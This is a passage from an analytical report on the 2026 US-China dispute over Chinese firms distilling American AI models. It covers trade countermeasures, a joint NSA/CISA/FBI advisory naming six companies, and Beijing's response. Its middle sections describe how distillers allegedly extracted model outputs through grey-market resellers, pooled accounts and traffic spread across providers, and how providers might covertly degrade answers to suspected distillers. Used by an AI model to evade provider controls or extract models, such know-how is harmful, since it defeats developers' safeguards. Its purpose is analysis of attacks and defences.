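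Bessent had talked about the agreement on television five days before Guo did, so China did not invent it. But the only formal announcement was Chinese, and it did not specify who would take part or what they would discuss. The newsletter aisafetychina collected the available clues in *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*. Bessent spoke of stopping powerful models from spreading to non-state actors. Before the summit, China's ambassador in Washington, Xie Feng, had suggested a "race to the top" on safety, which sounds broader. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University wrote that China would not accept "being folded passively" into review or compliance frameworks defined by the US alone. Bessent had proposed something close to such a framework on CNBC.

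US and Chinese officials had held formal talks on AI risks only once before, in Geneva in May 2024. Later that year, Joe Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons.

Neither side's public account from May suggests that the presidents discussed distillation, although Kratsios had issued his memo on it less than three weeks before Trump arrived. The dialogue that Beijing kept citing in the distillation dispute began as a proposal about dangerous models and who might get hold of them.

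### What "the consensus" covers

Chinese officials constantly refer to the "consensus", or "common understandings", that the two presidents reached. (Both are official translations of the Chinese *gongshi*.) Wang says the most important part is an agreement to build "a constructive China-U.S. relationship of strategic stability", which is supposed to guide relations for the next three years and beyond. The presidents also agreed to more contact between their diplomats, armed forces and police, and in fields such as public health and farming. On trade, the two sides would set up the two boards, keep their earlier agreements, address complaints about access to farm markets and cut some tariffs on each other's goods.

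The White House adopted the phrase about strategic stability and added that the relationship would rest on "fairness and reciprocity". The Asia Group's *Washington and Beijing Produce Divergent Readouts on Trump-Xi Summit* (2026) took this as a sign that the administration was absorbing Xi's way of describing the relationship. The two governments still used the phrase differently. Wang said stability meant keeping competition "within proper limits" and respecting each other's right to development. The White House did not explain what it meant by the phrase and moved on to aircraft and beef.

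The Commerce Ministry has relied on the broad Chinese reading. In June, in August and then in the distillation dispute, it accused Washington of disregarding the consensus or urged Washington to honour it. But neither government's account contains an American promise to stop putting Chinese companies on restricted lists. The closest thing to one is a pledge made in Busan, South Korea, where Trump and Xi met in October 2025 and paused their trade war. Paul Triolo, a specialist on Chinese technology, said each side had pledged to avoid steps that the other would regard as major escalations. He thought the main purpose of the Beijing summit was to reaffirm that pledge, and that this "did not appear to happen". His assessment appears in *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, a forum by Stanford University's DigiChina project. The Asia Group also found it unclear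 whether Washington had committed to hold off on new controls and listings.

So the complaint that an American listing breaks the consensus is mostly about the spirit of that consensus. The AI dialogue, however, is a specific item that China said both presidents had accepted, and Beijing could ask for it by name.

### The Chengdu meetings and the plan for September

Bessent had said in May that the AI talks could begin "within the next four to eight weeks", which would have meant mid-July at the latest. The talks missed that deadline, but officials did discuss distillation in July at meetings in Chengdu, in south-western China. US Commerce Department officials told Chinese regulators that they were worried about developers collecting the output of leading American models, and warned that some of this could amount to intellectual-property theft. Reuters did not reveal the exchange until November,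 in a report that AsiaOne published as *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026).

According to one US official, the Chinese side defended distillation as a standard technique for developing AI. It also said it was open to acting against conduct that did constitute IP theft, but made no concrete commitments. If this US account of private talks is accurate, the Chinese regulators were more flexible than the Commerce Ministry was in its public statement of 27 July, because they accepted that some ways of collecting a model's output might be theft. The concession would have been small, since nobody had agreed which ways those were.

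On 21 July five people told Reuters that the AI talks would take place in September, probably before Xi's planned visit to the US on the 24th. The dates, agenda, location and most of the participants were still unsettled, according to AsiaOne's *US, China to hold AI talks in September, sources say* (2026). Bessent, who was also threatening Chinese AI companies with sanctions, would lead the US side. When Fox Business asked him about the talks that day, he did not directly confirm them, but complained that many Chinese models had "watermarks" of American ones, presumably meaning recognizable traces.

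Trump confirmed the September visit on 23 July and said of AI that he and Xi would be "talking about it again". Asia Times (2026) quoted a Chinese columnist, Chen Xia, who expected the talks to produce "a handful of toothless risk management clauses" and no American concessions on technology.

Beijing nevertheless had its own reasons to want the meeting. Analysts told Reuters that its priorities were Mythos, American control over the release of future frontier models, and possible restrictions on Chinese open-weight models. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society wrote in the DigiChina forum that Chinese officials at first suspected Mythos was hype, or a pretext for denying them access, but then began to worry that American companies would build powerful hacking tools, keep China from using them, and leave its telecoms and infrastructure exposed. These concerns make it easier to believe that the Commerce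 Ministry's repeated offers to talk were sincere, even though they accompanied a threat.

On 7 September, the day before the three agencies issued their advisory, two sources told Reuters that the talks would take place in the middle of the month. A White House official said that "there is currently no planned AI-related meeting in mid-September", according to Reuters' *US, China Gear Up For Mid-September AI Safety Talks* (2026). The two governments agreed to establish the dialogue during Xi's visit, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026). But when China said on 9 September that it was still willing to talk, no meeting had been publicly confirmed.

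### June: the Pentagon's list and 56 American companies

China threatened retaliation less than a month after the presidents had announced stability. On 8 June the Pentagon added Alibaba, Baidu, the carmaker BYD and others to its list of Chinese military companies, usually called the 1260H list after a section of a 2021 defence law. Several accounts also name Tencent, but Geopolitechs' *Beijing's Calibrated Response to the 1260H Designations* (2026) points out that the Pentagon had already listed Tencent in 2025.

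A company on the list loses the Pentagon as a customer. From 30 June 2026 the Pentagon could no longer sign or renew contracts with listed companies, and from 30 June 2027 it may not buy their products through other suppliers either. Listing does not freeze a company's assets, and American suppliers may still sell to it. The indirect damage may be larger, since many multinationals treat a listing as a reason to find another supplier, whatever the law requires.

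The Commerce Ministry (MOFCOM) responded on 13 June. It told Washington to revoke the listings without delay and said, "Otherwise, China will take resolute and effective countermeasures." MOFCOM added that the US would bear the consequences. The threat was conditional, but few people can have expected Washington to revoke the listings.

Nine days later, on 22 June, two ministries acted. The Commerce Ministry put ten US entities on its export-control list, citing the Export Control Law and the regulation on dual-use items, which are goods and technology with both civilian and military uses. Exporters in China may no longer send such items to the ten, and no one in a third country may pass on Chinese-origin dual-use items to them, although an exporter can ask the ministry for permission in exceptional cases. The ten include several drone makers, the armoured-vehicle builder Oshkosh Defense,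 and two American rare-earth producers, MP Materials and USA Rare Earth.

The Finance Ministry banned government purchases of products from another 46 companies. A trade bulletin from Shenzhen's city government, 深圳市商务发展促进中心's *贸易相关措施与法律服务周报* (2026), lists all 46, including Lockheed Martin, Boeing's defence arm and the newer weapons firms Anduril and Shield AI. The ministry cited only "relevant laws and regulations" as its authority. It exempted US-owned businesses operating in China, so a Chinese hospital or school can still buy products that these companies make there.

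China seems to have deliberately modelled the two measures on the Pentagon's, stopping purchases from American companies as the Pentagon did with Chinese ones. On 25 June China's Ministry of Commerce confirmed that both measures were a response to the list and said that all the American companies were "military-related".

The restrictions did little damage. The US has embargoed arms sales to China since 1989, so most of the 46 companies had no Chinese government business to lose. The defence contractors on the export-control list generally did little trade with China, and Geopolitechs thought the two rare-earth producers were already very unlikely to get Chinese feedstock or separation technology. The law firm Arnold & Porter noted that China had left American consumer-technology and biotech companies alone, even though the Pentagon had added Chinese companies in both fields to its list.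 The firm's *China Imposes Export Control and Government Procurement Restrictions on Designated U.S. Companies* (2026) suggested that Beijing saw more benefit in avoiding a serious escalation.

Still, Geopolitechs had put the chance of any retaliation at about 30%. When the Pentagon listed Tencent and the battery maker CATL in 2025, Beijing protested and promised to defend its companies, but no visible penalty followed. This time Beijing retaliated within two weeks of the listing. It also had time to prepare. On 13 February, the Pentagon published a version of the list that included Alibaba and withdrew it in less than an hour, according to the Shenzhen bulletin's summary of Alibaba's lawsuit against the Pentagon.

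### August: drones, forced labour and printers

China's second round, on 5 August, responded to several American measures. The US Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which must authorize radio equipment before companies can sell it in the country, had blocked new foreign-made drones in December 2025, though it later allowed some models. On 30 April it adopted measures to disqualify testing laboratories from countries without a mutual recognition agreement with the US, and in late July it moved against foreign-made humanoid robots and power inverters. The Department of Homeland Security also added 43 Chinese companies to a list under the Uyghur Forced Labor Prevention Act, which bars imports made with forced labour. *'No choice but to take necessary countermeasures'* (Wu and Leung, 2026), an Associated Press report, describes most of these triggers.

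China matched its penalties quite closely to the US measures, answering the drone ban with controls on its own drone exports. Chinese officials now review case by case every shipment to the US of drones, key components and related technology on the dual-use control list, and exporters can't use the simplified licensing available elsewhere. The Commerce Ministry imposed the controls in its Announcement No. 34, under the same export-control law and regulation as in June, according to the August bulletin from the Shenzhen Commerce Development Promotion Center (深圳市商务发展促进中心). China had already lost part of its export market for drones, but American companies that build their own may still need Chinese parts, which the controls cover.

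The ministry used the Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law to retaliate for the forced-labour listings. It put six American entities, including Applied DNA Sciences, Altana Technologies and the non-governmental organization Human Rights in China, on its countermeasure list for helping the US carry out sanctions related to Xinjiang. It added a seventh, Compliance Testing LLC, for assisting the FCC. Organizations and individuals in China may not do business or cooperate with any of them. The law firm CMS warned investors in *China strengthens counter-sanctions and export control regime* (2026) that this ban also binds the Chinese subsidiaries of foreign companies.

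China also retaliated in kind in the dispute over testing laboratories. Many electrical products need a Chinese safety certificate, known as CCC, and inspectors later revisit the factory to check that production still meets the standard. China's certification authority stopped using American agencies for these inspections. American manufacturers can still get certified, but they need an inspector from a non-American agency.

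The investigation into printers and copiers is the hardest to match with anything Washington had done. The Commerce Ministry opened it under Article 41 of the Foreign Trade Law to find out whether imported office machines with foreign system software threaten national security. In *Measures unveiled to counter US curbs*, Zhong and Zhang (2026) reported for China Daily that it was the first such investigation under that law. In *商务部集中发布四项反制措施*, 解, 蒋 and colleagues (2026), lawyers at the Chinese firm Han Kun, traced the concern to June 2025, when China's Ministry of State Security warned that printers could leak secrets through driver software, electromagnetic signals or data left in memory. The investigation may therefore be partly motivated by real security concerns. It has not yet led to any ban, but foreign suppliers of office equipment are left waiting for the outcome.

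The day after the package, Chinese regulators also opened a cybersecurity review of products that the American company Palo Alto Networks sells in China, though they did not announce it as a countermeasure.

The measures of both rounds, with the instruments behind them, were:

| Date | Target | Legal instrument | What it forbids |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 June | 10 US entities, mostly defence and rare earths | Export Control Law and dual-use regulation | Supplying them with Chinese dual-use items, unless the ministry approves |
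| 22 June | 46 US defence companies and affiliates | Finance Ministry notice citing no specific law | Government purchases of their products, except from US-owned businesses in China |
| 5 August | 7 US entities | Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law | Any transaction or cooperation with them by people or organizations in China |
| 5 August | Drone exports to the US | Export Control Law and dual-use regulation | Shipping listed items without a case-by-case review |
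| 5 August | Imported printers and copiers | Foreign Trade Law, Article 41 | Nothing so far |
| 5 August | US product-certification agencies | Decision of the certification authority | Follow-up factory inspections for CCC certificates |

China's delay is harder to measure than it was in June. The Commerce Ministry had objected to the drone ban about 225 days before it acted. The FCC had voted on testing laboratories 97 days before China's response and had made its decision on robots and inverters only about a week before. Beijing seems to have let grievances accumulate and then responded to them together.

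The ministry explicitly aimed the 5 August package at the FCC and Homeland Security. It was not a response to the dispute over distillation, and Washington had not yet penalized any Chinese company for distillation. The package came nine days after the ministry's 27 July warning about distillation, the same interval as in June, but the timing was a coincidence.

### Tools in reserve

China used only some of its legal tools that summer. It has an Unreliable Entity List, on which it had earlier placed some of the same defence companies over arms sales to Taiwan. It also has rules against what it considers improper foreign jurisdiction. On 19 August its Justice Ministry invoked them against the European Union's investigation of the retailer JD.com, according to 深圳市商务发展促进中心. Beijing might use those rules if American investigators demanded records from a Chinese AI company.

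The instrument best suited to a dispute over AI may be one that the Commerce Ministry issued on 22 June, the same day as the first penalties, which attracted far more attention. It allows the ministry to investigate foreign measures that harm the security of China's supply chains. The ministry can also target a foreign company that causes or threatens substantive harm by breaking off normal dealings with Chinese organizations or discriminating against them. In judging the harm, the ministry may consider the flow of technology and data as well as goods. It can then bar the company from trading with China, investing there or dealing with anyone in the country, and keep its staff out. If the company refuses to cooperate, the ministry may decide the case on the information it already has.

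This description could conceivably cover an American AI developer that turns away Chinese-owned customers. The ministry would have to explain how access to a chatbot or a coding model belongs to a supply chain. That argument would be strained, but perhaps not hard for officials to make, since they both write the rules and interpret them.

### How literally to take a warning

The June case is the best evidence that the Commerce Ministry carries out its threats. The ministry set a condition, Washington ignored it, and the penalties followed in nine days. The ministry's wording may have been a clue. After the Pentagon's listing, the Foreign Ministry promised only "necessary measures", a stock phrase that often leads to no action, while the Commerce Ministry promised "countermeasures" and assigned blame for the consequences in advance. Geopolitechs called the sharper tone somewhat unusual at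 the time. On distillation, the Commerce Ministry used the milder phrase in July and the stronger one in September. One case is too little to establish a pattern, but the change was probably deliberate.

Despite these two rounds of retaliation, China answered most American restrictions with no more than a protest. Between the Busan meeting and June, the US Treasury occasionally added Chinese companies to its sanctions list, and Beijing mostly did not retaliate. On 23 July the Pentagon restricted some Chinese research institutions. MOFCOM said that China "strongly deplores and firmly opposes" the decision, but did not give it as a reason for the August package.

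When China did retaliate, it was responding to a measure that Washington had already adopted, not to an accusation. The penalties were much milder than the language around them, and the ministry itself called the August package "overall restrained". China could do the most damage by restricting rare earth exports, but it had suspended its main restrictions until November 2026 as part of the truce, and it left that suspension in place both times. The ministry's warnings are thus a fair guide to whether China will respond if Washington acts, but a poor guide to how much the response will hurt.

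China would also find it harder to choose targets in a dispute over distillation. In June and August, it could penalize companies in the industries under dispute, drones and testing. But a ban on doing business in China would do little harm to Anthropic and OpenAI, which do not offer their models there. To cause significant losses, China would have to penalize American companies that do sell there, and some of those, like Nvidia, had defended distillation in July.

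## 8 September 2026: what the US security agencies alleged

Washington had still not penalized any Chinese company for distillation when the NSA, CISA and FBI published their joint advisory, numbered AA26-251A, on 8 September. Much of it was familiar. Anthropic had already accused four of the six companies, and Kratsios had made the charge about Moonshot and Fable in July. But three security agencies had never before put their names to a list of companies and of the American models each one had allegedly distilled, as 안 (2026), in *[안광섭 AI 진테제] 미 정부 사이버보안 권고문이 의미하는 것*, pointed out. (안 teaches at Sejong University in Seoul and also helps MiniMax sell its products in South Korea, a connection the columnist disclosed.)

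### "The core—not merely a supplement"

The agencies' central claim is that Chinese companies' distillation campaigns "form the core—not merely a supplement—of their AI development strategy". This goes further than Anthropic's statement in February that the laboratories' progress depended "in significant part" on American models. If the agencies are right, a Chinese developer that lost access to Claude and GPT would lose its main way of keeping up.

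The agencies infer that outputs from American models are the core of the companies' work from the "sheer scale" and sophistication of the campaigns. This inference is weak, because the effort a company puts into collecting outputs shows only how much it wants them. To show that the outputs are central, the agencies would need other evidence, such as the share of the training data that came from American models, or how much worse the finished model would be without it. They gave neither. Their overall count, "billions of tokens across millions of exchanges/requests" since at least late 2024, is vaguer than the figures already in public. Anthropic alone had attributed nearly 45 million exchanges to four of the companies.

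The agencies added that distillation greatly shortens development and reduces its cost. They called DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the distilled data.

### What Beijing supposedly knew

The companies did all this "likely with Chinese government awareness", according to the agencies' summary, or "likely with the knowledge of the Chinese government", as they put it later. The agencies therefore alleged that officials likely knew about the campaigns, but not that they ordered, paid for or organized them. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* noted this caution, which contrasts with the detail on technique. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) noted that the agencies presented no direct evidence of state direction and only inferred that the government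 was aware. Some coverage went beyond alleging knowledge. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* described the practice as "tacitly encouraged" by leaders in Beijing.

"Likely" is also a hedge, which American intelligence analysts conventionally use for a probability of 55 to 80%. If the agencies followed that convention, they saw at least a 20% chance that Beijing did not know. They also did not specify which officials knew, or since when. Any official who read the news had heard of the allegations by September 2026, so the claim matters only if someone in government knew earlier, or knew more than had been reported.

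According to SecureWorld, the resellers that supplied the companies were evading Chinese access controls as well as American ones. This complicates the idea that the Chinese government quietly approved. It is quite possible that officials knew and tolerated a breach of their own rules for the sake of the result, but that would fall short of running the operation.

### The six companies

The agencies gave DeepSeek and Moonshot long lists and dealt with the other four in a few sentences each:

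| Company | Period | American models named | Abilities sought | Chinese models said to have benefited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Late 2024 to mid-2025 | Claude 3.7, Sonnet 4, Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.1; Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash previews; GPT-4, GPT-4o, GPT-4 Mini, GPT-4 Nano and GPT-5; Grok 4 | Legal work, rule-driven API tasks, writing from chain-of-thought drafts, agentic functions, question answering, creative and occupational writing | R1, V3 |
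| Moonshot | Since at least mid-2025 | Claude Sonnet 3.7, 4, 4.5 and 4.5 Thinking, Opus 4.1 and Fable 5; GPT-3, GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, GPT-5, GPT-5 Codex, GPT-5 Pro and gpt-oss-20b; Gemini 2.5 Pro, Flash and Flash-Image, and Nano Banana; Grok Code Fast-1 | Software engineering, mathematics, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning | Kimi K2, Kimi K3 |
| Alibaba | Late 2025 | "Claude-4", Claude Opus, Claude Sonnet; GPT-5 | Software engineering, customer-service dialogue, image and character creation | Qwen family |
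| MiniMax | Late 2025 | Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Opus; Gemini 1, 2.5 Pro and 3 Pro | Chain-of-thought reasoning, software engineering, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning | M2 |
| StepFun | Late 2025 to early 2026 | Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.1 and Opus 4.5; GPT-5.2, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.1 Codex, GPT-5 Mini and GPT-5 Pro | Coding, agentic functions | Step 4 |
| Z.AI | By mid-2026 | GPT-5.5; Claude Opus 4.8 | Chain-of-thought reasoning | None named in SecureWorld's account |

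The agencies accuse DeepSeek of targeting the broadest range of abilities. Its R1 model became known for reasoning, but they allege that the company also targeted skills that paying customers want, such as legal work and occupational writing.

The agencies wrote that Moonshot had extracted "significant" Fable 5 data to train K3 and GPT-4o data to train K2. They repeated Kratsios's conclusion about Fable but didn't say when the extraction took place. A date would have done much to settle July's argument over whether Moonshot had time. The NSA may well know more than outside researchers, so its endorsement carries some weight, but it gave those researchers nothing new to check.

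The Alibaba entry gives surprisingly little detail. The agencies date Alibaba's activity to late 2025 and leave out the campaign from April to June 2026, the largest Anthropic had ever reported, which it had described to two senators. It is also unclear how many models the agencies meant by "Claude-4", because that generation includes an Opus and a Sonnet.

Some of the conduct alleged in MiniMax's entry is not distillation. The agencies allege that MiniMax's own programmers used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, to write and refine software. This would have broken Anthropic's ban on Chinese customers, but using Claude to write code does not in itself train a model on Claude's answers. MiniMax also allegedly tried to trick Claude Code into identifying itself as a MiniMax product. *US Agencies Warn Chinese AI Firms Are Extracting Advanced AI Models* (Paganini, 2026) suggests that MiniMax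 wanted to change how the tool behaved. MiniMax may instead have wanted cleaner training data, since a model trained on answers that mention Claude tends to identify itself as Claude.

The agencies alleged that Z.AI had taken billions of tokens from two very recent models. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) had reported in June that the testing company Artificial Analysis ranked Z.AI's GLM-5.2 alongside GPT-5.5, at about a fifth of the cost. The similar ranking is suggestive because GPT-5.5 is one of the models Z.AI allegedly used, but competing frontier models often score alike, and a leaderboard cannot show how a model got its score.

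### How the companies allegedly got access

The agencies describe three ways the companies gained access, often in combination. The companies bought access from resellers in a grey market of "transfer stations", which charge a fraction of the official price. They also bought premium subscriptions in bulk and shared them among teams of developers. Finally, they spread their requests across accounts, cloud providers and intermediary services, some of which automatically remove user information, so that no single provider saw the whole campaign. StepFun allegedly organized this around pools of employee accounts. When a provider blocked one route, the traffic moved to another.

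The agencies also said the companies continually chose the cheapest route, much as a large business manages its cloud bills. SecureWorld took this as a sign of a disciplined production system rather than a research side project. It makes the campaigns look like a regular cost of production, and is probably the advisory's best support for the claim that distillation is more than a sideline.

The agencies also classified the conduct using MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of techniques for attacking AI systems, modelled on one that security analysts use to describe hacking by states. They added four kinds of behaviour that the catalogue did not yet cover. For 안, this was the largest change. Until then, distillation had mostly been a breach of a provider's terms, for which the provider could close the account or sue. The agencies described it in the vocabulary of cyberattacks. Even so, the specific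 rule they accuse the companies of breaking in their summary is still the American companies' terms of use. The summary does not contain the words "theft" or "trade secrets", though both were in CNN's headline.

### Dates that don't fit

The DeepSeek entry has a problem with its chronology. DeepSeek released the original V3 on 26 December 2024 and the original R1 on 20 January 2025. Most of the American models that it supposedly distilled to train them did not exist yet:

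| American model on DeepSeek's list | Release | Earliest R1 or V3 version released afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | Original V3 |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | Original V3 |
| "GPT-4 Mini" | July 2024 if this means GPT-4o mini; April 2025 if GPT-4.1 mini | Original V3, or R1-0528 |
| Claude 3.7 | February 2025 | V3-0324 (March 2025) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash previews | April 2025 | R1-0528 (May 2025) |
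| "GPT-4 Nano" | April 2025, if this means GPT-4.1 nano | R1-0528 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 22 May 2025 | R1-0528, six days later |
| Grok 4 | 9 July 2025 | V3.1 (August 2025) |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 5 August 2025 | V3.1 |
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | V3.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29 September 2025 | V3.2 (December 2025) |

Of the models on the list, only GPT-4, GPT-4o and perhaps "GPT-4 Mini" came out early enough to have been used in training the original R1 and V3, which unsettled markets in January 2025. All three are OpenAI's, so the list is compatible with what David Sacks alleged that month. The listed models from Anthropic, Google and SpaceXAI came out too late.

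However, DeepSeek reused the names R1 and V3 for later versions, and every American model on the list came out before at least one of them, as the right-hand column shows. A few of the intervals are very short. R1-0528 came out six days after Claude Sonnet 4, which is hardly enough time to collect Sonnet 4's answers, train on them and release the result. But V3.1 came out three months later and could have used them. If "R1 and V3" means the whole series up to December 2025, the list is possible.

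The stated period is harder to reconcile with the models named. The agencies wrote that DeepSeek did this "between late 2024 and mid-2025". A loose reading of "mid-2025" could include Grok 4 and perhaps the two models from early August, but not Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released at the end of September. Even if the agencies meant a later DeepSeek version, the distillation of Sonnet 4.5 would still fall outside the period. They also described R1 as "released in early 2025", so they seem to have meant the original.

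Most likely, somebody compiled a list running to the end of 2025 and put it under a description of an earlier campaign. That would be careless, but it would not make the accusation false. The mismatch in dates does make the list unreliable as evidence of how DeepSeek built R1, released in January 2025, though a casual reader will take it that way.

MiniMax's entry has a smaller version of the same fault. MiniMax released M2 in October 2025, before Google released Gemini 3 Pro in November, so Gemini 3 Pro can only have improved a later model such as M2.1, released in December. StepFun's entry doesn't have this fault, because all nine models in it were available by the end of 2025.

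Moonshot's list includes both Gemini 2.5 Flash Image and "Nano Banana", the popular name for the same model, so the agencies apparently counted it twice. The list also includes GPT-3, although OpenAI had retired the original GPT-3 models in January 2024, well before the campaign's stated start, and a company of Moonshot's ability would have had little to learn from them. The entry may be shorthand for the later GPT-3.5. 안 cites a table with 14 source models for DeepSeek and 17 for Moonshot, but the lists in version 1.0 of the advisory have 12 and 18.

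The strangest entry is gpt-oss-20b, which OpenAI released in August 2025 as an open-weight model under a permissive licence. Moonshot could have run it on its own machines without opening an account, using a reseller or hiding its identity. Training on its outputs would be what the Frontier Model Forum calls authorized distillation, so the model does not belong on a list of extracted "restricted proprietary functionalities".

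The inclusion of gpt-oss-20b may, however, hint at where the list came from. If the agencies had relied only on American developers' records, the model would probably not have appeared, since OpenAI can't see who runs it. They may have obtained records from closer to Moonshot, such as an inventory of the teacher models it used, and copied them without removing the legitimate entry. Records from an intermediary that hosts both open and closed models would explain it equally well. Either source would be better evidence than the advisory shows, but this is guesswork from one line.

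### What the agencies published and what they withheld

The agencies published names, periods, models, abilities and a description of methods. The entries on individual companies do not include request logs, account numbers or sample prompts, and do not explain how the agencies connected any account to any company. The DeepSeek entry's only footnote cites DeepSeek's own technical report. In February, Anthropic had at least named the kinds of evidence it relied on, such as payment methods and metadata that matched particular staff.

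The agencies may have held back evidence to protect their sources, as security agencies often do. Without it, outsiders must take the attribution on trust. Warnings about hacking usually include technical traces, such as network addresses, that readers can check against their own records. The signs of distillation in this advisory, as 안 observed, are all patterns of behaviour. A provider can use them to look for distillers, but not to determine whether a distiller is DeepSeek or someone else.

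Some of the material also draws on what companies had already disclosed. According to SecureWorld, the agencies reported that MiniMax redirected its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours, and they cited industry disclosures about proxy networks with tens of thousands of fraudulent accounts. Anthropic had published the claim about MiniMax and similar account figures in February. (Paganini attributes the 24-hour switch to Moonshot, apparently by mistake.) CyberScoop's summary of what Moonshot sought, including agentic reasoning, data analysis and computer vision, also closely follows Anthropic's. Where the advisory and Anthropic agree on such points, there may be only one source. The entries on StepFun and Z.AI, which Anthropic did not name in February, are more likely to contain new information.

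### The three recommendations

More than half of the document is advice to American AI companies, by 안's reckoning, which makes it more of a defence manual than an indictment. The agencies recommended three immediate steps:

1. Detect suspicious prompts, accounts and networks. Warning signs include a new account that goes straight to maximum usage, and far more traffic than the number of subscriptions would explain.
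2. Subtly alter the answers given to suspected distillers, so that the answers are worth less as training data.
3. Share information among model developers, cloud platforms and the intermediary services that resell access, since each sees only part of a campaign.

The second step, changing the responses sent to a suspected distiller, is controversial. A provider could shorten the model's reasoning, reach the right conclusion by a different argument, vary the style, or send the request to a weaker model without saying so. A student model trained on shallow worked solutions learns to reason shallowly. The agencies advised against telling the suspected distiller, who could then switch accounts or discard the spoiled data, but they wanted providers to inform AI safety researchers and outside evaluators of such changes.

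Some suspects will be innocent. The Next Web wrote that every false positive is an ordinary customer who gets worse answers and has no way to know. 안 found an everyday explanation for most of the warning signs. Round-the-clock requests may come from a scheduled overnight job, and a burst of activity from a new account may be a company testing the product in its first week. A business that has Claude classify 100,000 internal documents produces almost the same traffic as a distiller. The provider would have to read the prompts to tell them apart, which creates a privacy problem.

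Distillers are also rare among customers, so even an accurate detector can flag mostly innocent accounts. If a provider has a million business accounts and 1,000 of them belong to distillers, a detector that catches 95% of distillers and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else would flag 950 distillers and 9,990 innocent customers. More than nine in ten of the accounts getting worse answers would have done nothing wrong. To wrongly flag only about 100 customers, the provider would have to cut its false-positive rate to one in 10,000.

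Hsiao (2026), in *US security agencies tell AI firms to degrade answers*, reported that the agencies meant the altered answers for "high-confidence" malicious requests, although the advisory's summary refers only to "suspected" ones. According to 안, the agencies also warned that adding noise to a model's output makes it less useful and requires careful tuning and testing. They wrote that comparing activity across several providers could raise confidence enough to justify the practice with almost no harm to normal users. 안 inferred that without such a comparison there may well be harm. The provider alone decides how much confidence is enough, and a customer whose results get slightly worse can't tell whether the cause is a model update, a change in the prompt or a secret downgrade.

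Some of these methods do more harm than others, though. A customer who unknowingly gets a weaker model has lost what they paid for, but a correct answer reached by an unusual argument does them little harm. A provider could reserve the harsher measures for the surest cases. SecureWorld raised a problem that remains even if every suspect is guilty, which is that any heavy user may wonder whether their own answers are genuine now that the recommendation is public. Distillers have read it too, and the agencies reported that the Chinese companies already run quality checks to detect such defences.

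So the second recommendation depends on the third, which had no mechanism for carrying it out. SecureWorld noted that the agencies did not specify who would bring the competing laboratories together or what legal protection they would have. Antitrust law remained an obstacle, and Lawfare supported the Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act, a bill that would create an exemption.

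Better defences seem possible. In October, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reported early evidence that new methods had reduced the data distillers harvest by around 90 to 99%. Anthropic can only measure the harvesting it detects, but even a much smaller reduction would help test the agencies' central claim. If distillation is the core of what the six companies do, their next models should perform worse.

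The advisory did not freeze any assets, stop any sales or charge anyone with a crime, and American AI companies were free to ignore its advice. Nick Andersen, CISA's acting director, could only "strongly urge" them to protect their platforms against campaigns that "threaten to close the gap" with American companies, according to MeriTalk, a government technology news site. Penalties would have to come from the Treasury or the Commerce Department. The firmest statement from either that Lyngaas reported in *US claims Chinese AI firms are carrying out ‘industrial-scale’ theft* was Bessent's threat that sanctions would be "on the table".

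## 9 September 2026: how China's two ministries replied

China's Foreign Ministry replied first, at its daily briefing on the afternoon of 9 September. When a reporter from the news agency AFP asked about the advisory, spokesperson Mao Ning gave a short answer about self-reliance and cooperation. The Commerce Ministry published a much longer statement that evening, which contains the threat to retaliate and nearly all of China's argument. Yicai, a Chinese business news service, had posted the full text by 21:39 in *商务部回应美方所谓AI蒸馏指控* (2026).

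### The Commerce Ministry's argument

China's Ministry of Commerce (2026) wrote its statement as an answer to an unnamed reporter, a common format for prepared positions in China. It began by denying that the charge of "industrial-scale" distillation had any basis in fact or law. This is narrower than denying that Chinese companies distil American models. The ministry could have denied that any Chinese company had distilled Claude or GPT, but it did not. It put "industrial-scale" in quotation marks, but when it complained further on about American threats over Chinese companies' distillation, it dropped the quotation marks and the "so-called" that it had used in July. This may be loose drafting, but it fits the rest of the statement, in which the ministry described distillation as something developers all over the world do.

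It offered no specific facts against the charge and cited no statute. In July it had given two reasons for doubting the charge, the close release dates and the Chinese models' lead in some skills, but this time it repeated neither. A Chinese specialist in intellectual-property compliance made the legal point better, telling Caixin (2026) that American companies had lobbied instead of suing because neither country's law clearly defines distillation.

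The ministry next argued that distillation is a neutral technique in wide use, including by American companies. The three agencies had already conceded that the technique is legitimate and were objecting to disguised accounts and broken terms of use, so this part of the reply mostly did not address their complaint. The ministry also wrote that distillation makes "more efficient use of human knowledge" and helps developing countries catch up. The phrase about human knowledge hints at the argument that a model's answers derive from what humanity has written, so the company that trained it has a weak claim to stop others learning from them. The Next Web's *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears* came closer to making this argument, noting that American laboratories face a growing number of lawsuits over training material they did not license. It also accepted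 that getting round access controls is different from scraping the open web.

The ministry also alleged double standards. It said Chinese companies open their models to everyone, while American companies distil those models and complain when Chinese companies do the same. In July it had introduced the claim about American distillation with "it is understood". In September it attributed the claim to American companies' own research reports, which it said disclose extensive distillation of Chinese models. It still named no company or report, but outsiders can at least check a claim about published documents.

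Xinhua's English summary translated this passage imprecisely, saying that some American companies had disclosed distilling "a large number of Chinese models". The Chinese phrase describes the amount of distillation, not the number of models. The ministry also accused Washington of smearing a common practice as an "attack", probably a reference to Anthropic's term "distillation attacks". Xinhua translated the word as "aggressive acts", which loses the reference.

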